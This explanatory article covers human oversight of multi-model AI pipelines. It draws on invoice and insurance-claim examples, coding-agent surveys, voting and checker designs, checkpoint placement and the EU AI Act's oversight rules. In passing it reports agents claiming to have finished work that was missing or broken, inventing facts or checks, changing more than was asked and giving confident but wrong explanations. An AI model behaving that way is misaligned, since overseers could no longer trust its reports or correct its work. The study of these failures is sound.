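# Human oversight of multi-model AI pipelines: how much correction the operator must supply

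## What a multi-model pipeline is and where the operator fits

A multi-model pipeline uses several AI models or agents to handle the same piece of work, in parallel or in sequence. Most of the models are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to read and write documents. An agent is a model that can also act, such as by looking up a record or issuing a payment. Businesses use these pipelines to process invoices, insurance claims and financial filings, and medical researchers use them to sift published studies. The operator is the person who is responsible for the pipeline's output and can inspect, overrule or stop the models.

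Designers add models because one model may notice another's mistakes. Some mistakes survive anyway, and how much correction the operator must supply depends on what happens to them. An error may never reach the operator, or the operator may miss it. The operator may also introduce an error by changing something that was right. These cases have different remedies, so anyone who sets up a pipeline or judges its oversight has to distinguish them.

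### One invoice, three models and an operator

Suppose a building firm receives an invoice for scaffolding hire for €9,600 (€8,000 plus 20% tax). Two models from different developers read the scanned page separately, and each fills in a form with the supplier, the amounts, the due date and the bank account. A third model compares the forms, finds the firm's purchase order and recommends payment or refusal. When the forms match and the invoice fits the order, the pipeline pays without human review. On this invoice, a stain covers one digit of the bank account, and the two forms differ there. The third model therefore sends the case to the operator, a step called escalation. The operator finds the supplier's account in the firm's own records, enters the right digit and releases the payment.

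*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a working invoice system. Its components sort documents by supplier, split bundles into single invoices, convert pages into structured text, extract the fields and validate them. Several models can extract the same fields in parallel, and values on which they agree get a higher confidence score. A person reviews any discrepancies, along with documents that fail validation or score below a threshold, which the company typically sets between 80% and 90%. The reviewer sees the document beside the extracted data, with doubtful fields highlighted. Each review takes about 45 seconds, compared with 120 seconds to process the same invoice by hand.

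The review load is the share of cases, or the hours of work, that escalation sends to the operator. Gosmar and Zenezini put it at 15% of documents. They also report a 97% "automation rate", meaning that 926 of 955 documents stayed in the pipeline instead of going to older software or a manual portal. Those 926 must include many that a person checked.

### Exposure, catch and false correction

Three rates describe how an operator affects a pipeline's errors. The exposure rate is the share of the pipeline's errors that escalation sends to the operator. The catch rate is the share of errors sent to a reviewer that the reviewer finds and fixes. The false correction rate is the share of correct outputs sent to a reviewer that the reviewer makes wrong.

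The scaffolding invoice could go wrong on any of them. If the supplier has billed the same hire twice under two invoice numbers, both readers copy the page faithfully, and the third model finds a matching order, the firm pays twice. This is a failure of exposure. Such failures are usually caused by false agreement, where two or more models accept the same wrong answer, so no disagreement appears. The catch fails if the operator receives the stained invoice and confirms the wrong account number because it appeared first on the screen. The operator makes a false correction if they change a correct form to deduct a discount that the supplier had already deducted.

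The invented figures below show three pipelines that each process 1,000 invoices and get 40 of them wrong before any review.

| | Low exposure | Low catch | Many false corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices sent to the operator | 100 | 100 | 640 |
| Wrong invoices among them | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong invoices the operator fixes | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct invoices the operator spoils | 0 | 0 | 30 |
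| Wrong invoices at the end | 30 | 30 | 30 |

All three finish with the same accuracy. A more careful reviewer would not improve the low-exposure pipeline, where the reviewer already fixes every error that arrives. In the low-catch pipeline, every error already reaches the reviewer, so escalating more cases would not help. In the last column, the operator has a false correction rate of only 5% but reviews 600 correct invoices, so the errors they introduce nearly cancel out the ones they fix.

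An outsider can therefore learn little about the oversight from an overall accuracy figure. On a test set of 100 documents, Gosmar and Zenezini measured 92.5% accuracy with automated checks alone and 98.5% once people reviewed flagged documents and their corrections fed back into the models' instructions. The remaining errors may never have been flagged, or reviewers may have missed them, and the fix depends on which happened. When an invoice passes its arithmetic checks, such as subtotal plus tax equalling the total, the software raises its confidence in those fields to near certainty. This saves a good deal of review and is sound for misread digits, but it doesn't guard against duplicate bills, which pass the same checks.

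### Common arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, several models answer the same question in parallel and vote, and the designer must decide how to handle a split vote. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) compares two rules for agents that screen medical studies. Under one rule, the majority settles every split, and a person sees only the records that end as "maybe". Under the other, a person also sees the splits. The majority rule takes less human time, but it overrules a lone dissenting model even when that model is right. Voting also depends on error correlation, the degree to which models fail on the same cases, where 0 means their errors are independent. When models share a blind spot, they agree on the wrong answer and the vote can't correct it.

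Other pipelines have one model draft and another check the draft. *ActuBench* (2026), a pipeline that writes actuarial test questions, has one model draft, another audit the wrong answer options and a third verify the result independently. Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing*, built a looping version for company filings. Their checker tests formats, looks for support in the source text and confirms identities such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity, then returns failures to the drafter with a critique. After three rounds the system releases its best version with a low-confidence flag, which is useful only if someone receives it.

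The checker should probably be a different model from the drafter. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) asked a single model to verify its own invoice reconciliation in five trials where its first answer was correct. In three, it switched to a wrong answer. Five trials are weak evidence, but the concern makes sense because a model that reviews itself brings the same misunderstandings to the review. Their system uses drafters and critics from different providers, and any critic can veto a result.

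Models can also debate, reading one another's answers and revising their own over several rounds. Motger's survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) found that most designs let every model read every other model's messages word for word and then take a vote. Researchers adopted this pattern by convention, without systematic comparison. Debate can make the operator's job harder because models may lead one another into the same mistake, removing the disagreement that would have triggered escalation.

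In a chain of specialists, each stage has a different job. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes a nine-stage invoice chain: a classifier, an extractor, four validators, a stage that standardises line items, one that writes the decision and one that logs it. A single agent with 18 software tools runs all nine stages, so the number of stages doesn't measure the number of independent opinions. The chain skips its remaining validation stages once one rejects an invoice, so an operator who reviews a wrongly rejected invoice will find that some checks never ran.

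Mistakes made early in a chain tend to grow because each later stage builds on them, as Kulkarni and Kulkarni note. A central check helps limit this growth. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks. Agents that worked in isolation, with no check before the system combined their outputs, amplified errors 17.2-fold on the study's measure, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent checked the outputs. The benchmarks covered tasks such as web browsing, coding and financial analysis, so the multiples will not carry over to an invoice desk, though a central check would plausibly reduce error amplification there too.

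Real systems mix these arrangements. Gosmar and Zenezini describe a chain with an optional vote in the middle and a checker at the end. Adding models does not always improve the answers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one model did better than several on questions requiring linked steps when both had the same amount of computation for thinking.

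### What the models disagree about

Models can disagree about facts, about what their instructions mean, or merely about wording, and only some of these disputes need a person.

The dispute over the stained digit is factual. The right answer exists outside the models, and a lookup in the supplier register would have settled it without the operator. Many disputes are like this. *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (2026) reports a human review of cases where AI graders disagreed. The most common source was tasks that need exact mathematical or logical verification, where a grader had rewarded a wrong answer or penalised a right one. Graders disagreed on 38.2% of logical reasoning answers and 29.4% of summaries, but on only 9.0% of information extraction answers. An invoice pipeline mostly extracts information, so its models should disagree less often than those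 in a pipeline that writes summaries. The operator is needed in a factual dispute when no calculation or record can resolve it, or when the pipeline can't get the evidence, for example because someone has to phone the supplier.

Now suppose the purchase order for the scaffolding was for €8,000, and the firm's instruction is to approve invoices that do not exceed the order. One model approves the invoice because it compares the net amount, while another refuses because it compares the total with tax, €9,600. Both have read the invoice correctly, so rereading it won't settle the dispute. Someone with authority has to decide what the instruction means, and that decision will apply to every later invoice. Disputes of this kind are the clearest case for a human decision.

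Unfortunately, they are also easy to miss. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues give the example of two agents that assume different ends to the fiscal year. The agent that combines their work receives conflicting figures with no sign of the conflicting assumptions. Often no conflict appears at all. In 522 working sessions of their system, users rejected 41 results that had passed every automated critic, a count that excludes any errors the users missed. The paper attributes the rejections to ambiguous requirements, matters of taste and unusual cases that needed specialist knowledge. The system sends contradictory verdicts from critics to a person, but none occurred in those sessions.

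Models also don't reliably ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could often recognise a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but seldom requested clarification when asked to answer it. The Claude models asked most often, but only on up to about 5% of ambiguous questions that came without context. A designer can get around this by scheduling human decisions in advance. *meta-pipe* (2026), a ten-stage pipeline for reviews of medical evidence, has five human decision points. Only one resolves disagreements about which studies to include. At the others, a person sets the question and the eligibility criteria, chooses the type of analysis, grades the evidence and interprets the result, whether or not any models disagree.

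Differences in wording rarely need the operator's attention. If one form has "scaffolding hire, March" and the other "hire of scaffolding (March)", either will do. Software that flags "Ltd" and "Limited" as a conflict adds to the review load without exposing any errors. The exception is text whose exact words have consequences, such as a letter refusing a claim, because disagreements over its wording are disagreements about meaning.

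### Approving, watching and reviewing

The operator can step in at different points in the process. One is the approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse an action before an agent takes it. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows a claim through such a system in Australia. A customer loses AUD 250 worth of food in a power cut and files a claim online. Separate agents confirm that her policy covers spoilage, match the claim to a recorded weather event, check for fraud and set the payout. Another agent summarises their decisions for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. The claim reaches the professional within five minutes. A person sees every claim, but only as a summary, so an error that the summary leaves out is hard to catch.

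The operator can also monitor the pipeline as it runs, with the power to stop it. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* mentions management dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes. This kind of monitoring can reveal trends, such as a sudden rise in refusals, but it is a poor way to find one wrong payment among thousands.

The operator can also review finished work, either all of it or the part that escalation selects. The hard case is the silent defect, an error in finished work that triggers no failed test or other visible warning, like the scaffolding bill that the firm pays twice. The selection rule determines which mistakes a person can find. In its German pet insurance business, Allianz routes a claim to human experts when the system's confidence is low, and the system processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. If it overpays one of those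 claims with high confidence, no reviewer checks the payment. In the Australian food claims, potential refusals go to experienced handlers, which protects customers against wrongful refusal but does less to prevent wrongful payment.

### Older lessons from automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described what automation leaves to human operators in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, long before language models. She argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate. These include stepping in when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine running. But operators who no longer do the routine running lose skill through lack of practice. The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training, because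 their operators rarely have to step in.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It can lead a person to follow bad advice, as when the operator confirms the suggested bank account although the firm's records show another. A person can also miss a problem because no warning appeared, as with the duplicate bill. Both experts and beginners show this bias, and working in a team does not necessarily remove it, so a second reviewer may also miss the error.

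Out-of-the-loop performance loss is the decline in awareness and skill among people who only monitor. When a China Airlines jet lost power in one engine, the autopilot compensated by lowering a wing, which hid the trouble from the crew. Once the autopilot was off, the aircraft rolled and fell steeply. Pipelines can hide trouble similarly. In the system of Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, when a task succeeds only after three retries, the managing layer receives the finished result without the history of failures, which stays in the logs for later audit.

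The comparison with cockpits is limited because an invoice can usually wait an hour, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they have time. Her point about practice still applies fully, though. She suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. For an invoice desk, that would mean processing some documents from scratch, which takes 120 seconds each instead of 45, according to Gosmar and Zenezini's figures.

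## Dividing the work between the operator and the agents

Bainbridge complained that designers leave people with the tasks they could not automate. The alternative is to decide, for each supervision task, who should do it. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scheme for this in their study of the remote control of undersea vehicles, with ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out that action if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7 it acts and informs the person afterwards. At level 10 it acts without informing or consulting anyone.

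Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. With the scaffolding invoice, for example, the pipeline reads pages at a high level of automation but drops to a low one when two readings of a bank account differ. The paper advises designers to consider first how a given level affects the person's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be.

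The levels describe who acts but leave out who sets the goal and who checks finished work. Sheridan's later account of supervisory control partly fills this gap with a cycle in which a person plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, compared this cycle with current practice. They watched 19 experienced software developers work with coding agents, had them draw their own supervision process, and analysed 102 Reddit threads from mid-2026. The written plan now also serves as the agent's instruction, so planning and the first round of teaching have merged. Reviewing finished work, which Sheridan counted as part of monitoring, is now a separate stage. So is waiting, because developers sometimes do something else while an agent runs.

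Most of the evidence on how operators and agents divide work comes from software development, where delegation has gone furthest. The order of the tasks probably carries over to an invoice desk, but the proportions may not, since an invoice is much shorter than a typical code change.

### Setting the goal and approving the plan

Setting the goal is the operator's job. An agent can't look up whether the firm's €8,000 limit includes tax if nobody at the firm has decided. But agents can help identify missing decisions. Some developers in Park and colleagues' threads instruct an agent to question them until nothing is unclear. Others have two models write separate plans and use the differences to find gaps.

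The operator's time is probably best spent on approving the plan. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. A plan can prevent many of the common problems if it states what the agent must leave alone and how to tell when the work is finished. The scaffolding firm's plan might allow payment only up to the net value of the order and forbid any change to a supplier's bank details. Developers also seem to see planning as a place for their own judgment, since 34% gave agents high autonomy in planning, compared with 53% in testing.

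An agent can draft the plan and a second agent can criticise it, but a person should approve it. Approving a plan, even a sound one, does not show that the agent followed it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. Several treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done and checked it instead of the code.

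### Monitoring the run

Software should do most of the monitoring. People are poor at watching systems in which little happens, as Bainbridge noted, and agents often work too fast to follow. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees rarely watched their agents and mostly noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The agents' stated reasoning was unreliable, and one interviewee estimated that 10% of explanations were confident but wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey a year later, 57% of developers said they watched the output and intervened when needed. The 2025 interviewees mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, which may explain the difference. Survey respondents may also overstate how closely they watch.

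One developer in Park and colleagues' threads describes a workable way to divide the work. A relay passes messages between two models, then freezes and alerts the developer if anything unusual happens. The developer decides in advance what counts as unusual and can still stop the run. The number of agents one operator can oversee this way depends largely on how often the alarms come.

### Reviewing the work

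Review is a good task to split between agents and people. Agents can check anything covered by a clear rule, such as whether a required test passes or whether a file that should have been left alone was changed. Park and colleagues found that developers delegate review more extensively than any other supervisory task. Some developers have models from several providers audit one another's work. Others run separate passes for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a single general review tends to produce generic advice. A person then reviews what remains.

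One developer defended this order by saying that agents and humans catch different types of error. That is plausible, but the study did not measure it. The threads also make the practice look more common than it is, because Park and colleagues selected those with the most material on supervision. Only 12% of Wu and colleagues' respondents relied on another AI tool to review code, while 63% compared the output with the requirements.

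The argument for a human reviewer is that no plan captures everything a person wants, and what it misses often shows only in the result. But reviewing takes effort. When Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate ten supervision activities, the ones most often rated very or extremely demanding were making sense of code that was not their own (59%), keeping track of what had changed across files, sessions or agents (58%) and judging output that might be wrong or incomplete (57%). Agents still reduced the workload for 83% of respondents, so developers have less work left to do, but that work is harder.

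Under that load, people take shortcuts. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted agents in areas they did not know well enough to judge. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the results were similar. This last habit is risky in a multi-model pipeline because false agreement between models produces the same confidence.

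### Correcting mistakes

The operator should usually make small corrections directly, since explaining a fix to an agent can take longer than making it. Larger corrections can go back to an agent, but this saves less time than it appears. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees felt they had to review the whole output again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts.

Agents may also respond to an error without correcting its cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next step but kept the false belief that had caused it. The operator therefore needs to correct the fact or instruction at its source and have the agents redo everything that depended on it.

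Developers turn recurring corrections into lasting rules. In the threads Park and colleagues studied, some developers keep a file of the agent's past mistakes, and others write a small program that checks every change for them. The firm's ruling on whether its limit includes tax would belong in such a file. A person should approve these rules, because a wrong rule causes errors in every later case it applies to. Some manual work is worth keeping for practice. One developer periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent to keep understanding the system, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

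### Accepting the result

Accepting an output means taking responsibility for it, and the operator cannot pass that responsibility to an agent. The operator can, however, set a rule in advance for which results the pipeline may release unseen. The rule should rest on more than the agent's own report. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

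Joshi and Rudow (2026), in *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, give an example of how such a rule can reduce review without removing many errors. They had agents judge whether 112 chatbot replies about self-harm were safe. A single agent sent an average of 17.2 replies to human review. In a chain, the first agent passed doubtful replies to specialist agents in business risk or law before any went to a person. The leanest version of the chain sent an average of 0.2 replies to human review, and accuracy rose from 70% to 88%.

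These percentages make sense only if an escalated reply counts as wrong. The number of wrong labels fell much less, from 15.0 to 12.2. If people had judged every escalated reply correctly, the single agent would have reached about 87% and the chain about 89%. The chain removes nearly all of the review load, which is valuable, but about 12 wrong labels go unreviewed.

### How far teams let agents run

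*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the developers of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 68% let the agent take at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% allowed fewer than five. People checked whether the output was correct for 74% of respondents, and 52% used a model as a judge, usually alongside people. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge sent low-confidence cases to experts and had people check a random sample of the confident ones. The random sample matters more for exposure because it can reveal errors the models are confident about.

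Teams kept runs short to stay in control. The survey dates from 2025, and limits on run length have probably loosened since. By mid-2026, a developer in Park and colleagues' threads described letting agents run for days based on a detailed plan. Many developers still involve a person at risky points, though. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 50% required an extra human review of high-risk changes. Only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

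How much freedom an agent gets depends more on the supervisor than on the task. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. Two operators of the same invoice pipeline could therefore supervise it differently unless the firm sets a policy for dividing the work. That policy has to cover the agents' actions as well as their outputs, because 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

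### Where to put the checkpoints

A limit of ten steps spaces human checks evenly, but errors tend to enter early. Wang and colleagues traced each failed run back to the earliest error that caused the failure. The median error entered 18% of the way through, which would be about step 6 in a run of 33 steps, and took another 67% of the run to surface. They could compare 88 of the runs with human labels marking the decisive mistake. In 37 of these, the error had entered before the labelled step, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

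The first checkpoint should therefore come before the work starts, and it should compare the task the agents received with the task the person set. In one of the systems, 20% of the failed runs went wrong because a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task. The second checkpoint should come wherever a fact enters a record that later stages will reuse. Agents had invented a fact, a result or a check in 26% of the runs, and requiring a source for every claim entered in the record would have stopped most of these. A third should come before any action that is hard to undo, such as a payment. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

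A person doesn't need to handle all three checkpoints. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent model reading the unused evidence could have addressed the error in 74% of runs, a task description fixed at the start in 67%, and human review in 33%. An agent can compare claims with their sources at the second checkpoint, while the operator concentrates on the task and the irreversible actions.

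These percentages are rough. A language model annotated the runs, and the researchers did not measure its agreement with human annotators. They also judged what each control could have reached, but did not rerun the agents to test those judgments. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how many successful runs the same checks would have interrupted. Almost none of the runs changed anything outside the system, so the argument for the third checkpoint is based on how hard actions are to undo, not on this study.

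### Why early errors cost more

An error takes more work to correct when more later results depend on it. Suppose the invoice pipeline reads the daily hire rate from a scaffolding contract, records it too high, and then checks 40 invoices against it. If the operator sees the mistake at once, they only have to correct one number. If they see it after the fortieth invoice, the correction takes about 150 minutes longer, because they must also review all 40 invoices again, which takes 30 minutes at 45 seconds each, and reclaim any overpayments, which might take two hours.

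That doesn't justify a checkpoint on every contract. If one contract in 50 contains such an error and each check takes two minutes, the operator spends 100 minutes checking for every error present. The checkpoint saves time if the operator always notices the error. If the operator catches only 60% of errors, it saves an average of 90 minutes for each error present, which is less than the time spent checking, so it is worthwhile only if the money at risk matters more than the time. The case for a checkpoint would be much weaker still for a rate that applies to a single invoice.

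Restoring an earlier saved state is often not enough without finding the error. Wang and colleagues estimated that a restore alone would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated it after a restore.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A pipeline that ranks job applicants would therefore be covered, but an ordinary invoice pipeline normally would not.

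Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its outputs correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override an output or decide not to use it. Article 14, as published by activemind.legal, also requires a stop button or similar way to halt the system safely. The organisation that uses the system must then appoint overseers with competence, training and authority. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* traces this duty to Article 26(2).

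The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The text reproduced by DATUREX allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, for any system. In the wording published by Mishcon de Reya, a system must enable oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate".

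These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

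### Whether people can do what the law requires

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that such policies depend on an ability people often lack. Green reviewed 41 policies and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithmic advice. In that research, people often missed an algorithm's mistakes, and they also overruled it when it was right. Green adds that requiring oversight can do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting blame to front-line staff who have little control over it. Green proposes that before an agency adopts a particular system, it should have to show evidence that people can oversee it.

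Article 14 names automation bias but relies on awareness of it, which seems to be weak protection. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long the developers had used agents.

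A stronger reply is that human oversight is only one of the safeguards the Act requires. The Act also requires risk management, accuracy and robustness, and it makes overseers responsible for the risks that remain despite these measures. A reviewer who catches half of the remaining errors is still useful, as long as nobody relaxes the other measures because a reviewer is there.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that oversight can work, provided the overseer has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. This answers the claim that oversight is hopeless, but it does not meet Green's demand for evidence, because someone still has to show that the conditions hold. An operator with 45 seconds and a summary can refuse a payment but may lack the information to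 know when to do so. A firm can find out by measuring the operator's catch rate before it relies on the review.

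## Letting the models settle a disagreement first

Designers often have the models try to settle a disagreement before the operator sees it. The models can take a majority vote, weight the votes by confidence, have a checker send work back, debate the question, or work together to reconcile two conflicting answers. Each method reduces the review load, but it may also reduce the exposure rate, because once the models have settled on a wrong answer, nothing shows the operator that they disagreed.

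### Majority vote

In a majority vote, the most common answer wins. Suppose three models each decide whether an invoice matches its order, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 72.9% of cases, exactly two in 24.3%, only one in 2.7%, and none in 0.1%. The vote is therefore wrong in 2.8% of cases, compared with 10% for a single model.

If the majority settles every split, the operator sees none of the vote's errors. An operator who receives every split reviews 27% of cases, which include 27 of every 28 errors the vote would have made. Most of these reviews change nothing, because the majority is right in nine splits out of ten. Real models share some of their errors, so their votes produce fewer splits and more unanimous mistakes than these figures imply.

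Voting requires one answer from each model, and the models can work at the same time. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model vote on questions from seven benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 72% to 77% with one model and from 62% to 72% with another. Voting works best on short answers, such as an amount or a yes or no, because software has to recognise when two answers are the same.

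### Weighted vote

A plain vote lets two weak models overrule a strong one. In a weighted vote, software adds up the weights behind each answer, and the highest total wins. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that if the models' errors are independent, the best weight for a model with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A model that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 80% of the time gets 1.39. Two of the weaker models have a combined weight of 2.77, so they can't outvote the stronger one.

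Weighting votes by accuracy helps mainly when the voters differ in accuracy. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared accuracy-weighted and plain votes in 60 settings. Weighting raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points in the seven settings where the voters differed most, and by 1.1 points in the other 53. Both figures are optimistic because the same questions were used to set and test the weights. With three strong models, weighting may not improve accuracy. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), a plain vote scored 94.2% on a benchmark of exam questions and a reliability-weighted vote scored 94.0%. On a harder version of the benchmark, weighting cut overconfident errors from 3.4% to 2.3%, which matters for oversight because confident errors rarely trigger escalation.

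A designer who has no past cases with known answers can't measure each model's accuracy, but can ask each model how confident it is and weight its vote by the reply. In a small test in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), one model answered each question 16 times and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and weighting by those ratings beat a plain vote. The method works only if a model's confidence is higher when it is right. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models with almost the same accuracy and found that one gained much more from confidence weighting than another, because its confidence tracked correctness better. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which confidence weighting did only slightly better than a plain vote, even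 with confidence adjusted to match how often the models were right.

A weighted vote gives the operator a margin of victory, which a plain vote between three models does not. A narrow margin is a reasonable ground for escalation.

### A checker that sends work back

When one model checks another's work, it sends rejected work back with written criticism, and the cycle repeats until the checker accepts the work or the pipeline reaches a limit. The main cost is retries. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues had their system match nine invoices from three suppliers against a company's expense records. A checker found that the extraction had missed the invoice numbers on one supplier's bills, the dates on another's and the dollar totals on the third's. It sent the work back until the fields were there, which took up to four attempts. Across the 392 sessions that needed a retry, everything after the first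 attempt used 38.6% of the credits charged to customers. The 28% of sessions that needed six or more extra attempts used 68% of those retry credits. Sending the case to the operator after five retries would therefore remove a good part of the cost.

The company could not tell how often its checkers rejected sound work, because it had no record of the right answers. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured this on 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted all of them and got 52 right. Three models then each reviewed the same 100 solutions without seeing the right answers: Flash-Lite itself, a mid-tier model from another family (gpt-oss-20b), and a weak model (Llama-3.1-8B) that could solve almost none of the problems. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite revised it once.

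| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% | 668 |
| Same model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% | 2,207 |
| Mid-tier, another family | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% | 3,511 |
| Weak model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% | 1,353 |

(Tokens are the units of text by which providers bill.)

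The mid-tier reviewer raised accuracy from 52% to 64% and made no correct answers wrong. Same-model review raised it to 58%, but that gain could be chance, and so could the gap between the two reviewers. The difference in false rejections is much clearer. The model rejected 35% of its own correct answers, compared with 2% for the mid-tier reviewer. These rejections did little harm only because the first model kept 15 of the 18 rejected answers. The three it changed all became wrong, including one that went from 17 to 7 after the reviewer mistakenly objected that 17 sets of three points could not form 17 different circles. If the model had changed all 18, accuracy would have fallen below the original 52%.

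The weak reviewer also came from another family, yet it doubled the cost and changed nothing, so using a different developer's model is not enough. The experiment covers one worker model and one kind of problem, and the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. A rate limit also cut off 16% of the mid-tier model's reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances, so that model may be better at finding errors than the table suggests.

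Mid-tier review left fewer wrong answers than same-model review, but its rejections exposed a smaller share of them. After mid-tier review, 36 answers were still wrong, and an operator who checked the 28 solutions the reviewer had rejected would see 15 of those errors, an exposure rate of 42%. After same-model review, 42 answers were wrong, and 35 of them were among the 59 solutions the reviewer had rejected, an exposure rate of 83%. A team with time to check more than half of its cases might prefer same-model review, but mid-tier review is the better choice for a team that wants the models to finish on their own.

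### How a worker's account affects the checker

A checker often receives the worker's answer along with a trace, the worker's written account of the steps it took, which may or may not be true. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a thorough-looking trace did not make checkers less careful. They gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria. Each task had one version with a correct recommendation and one in which the restaurant failed a single criterion. The evidence always included the customer review that revealed the failure. The researchers varied the trace from none to a step-by-step account in which the assistant claimed to have checked every criterion.

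The models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the trace. But the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with the most detailed one. One Qwen model's rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, changes small enough to be chance. Most of the overall increase came when the trace began to include claims that each point had been verified. The increase levelled off when the trace grew longer still, so length alone does not explain it.

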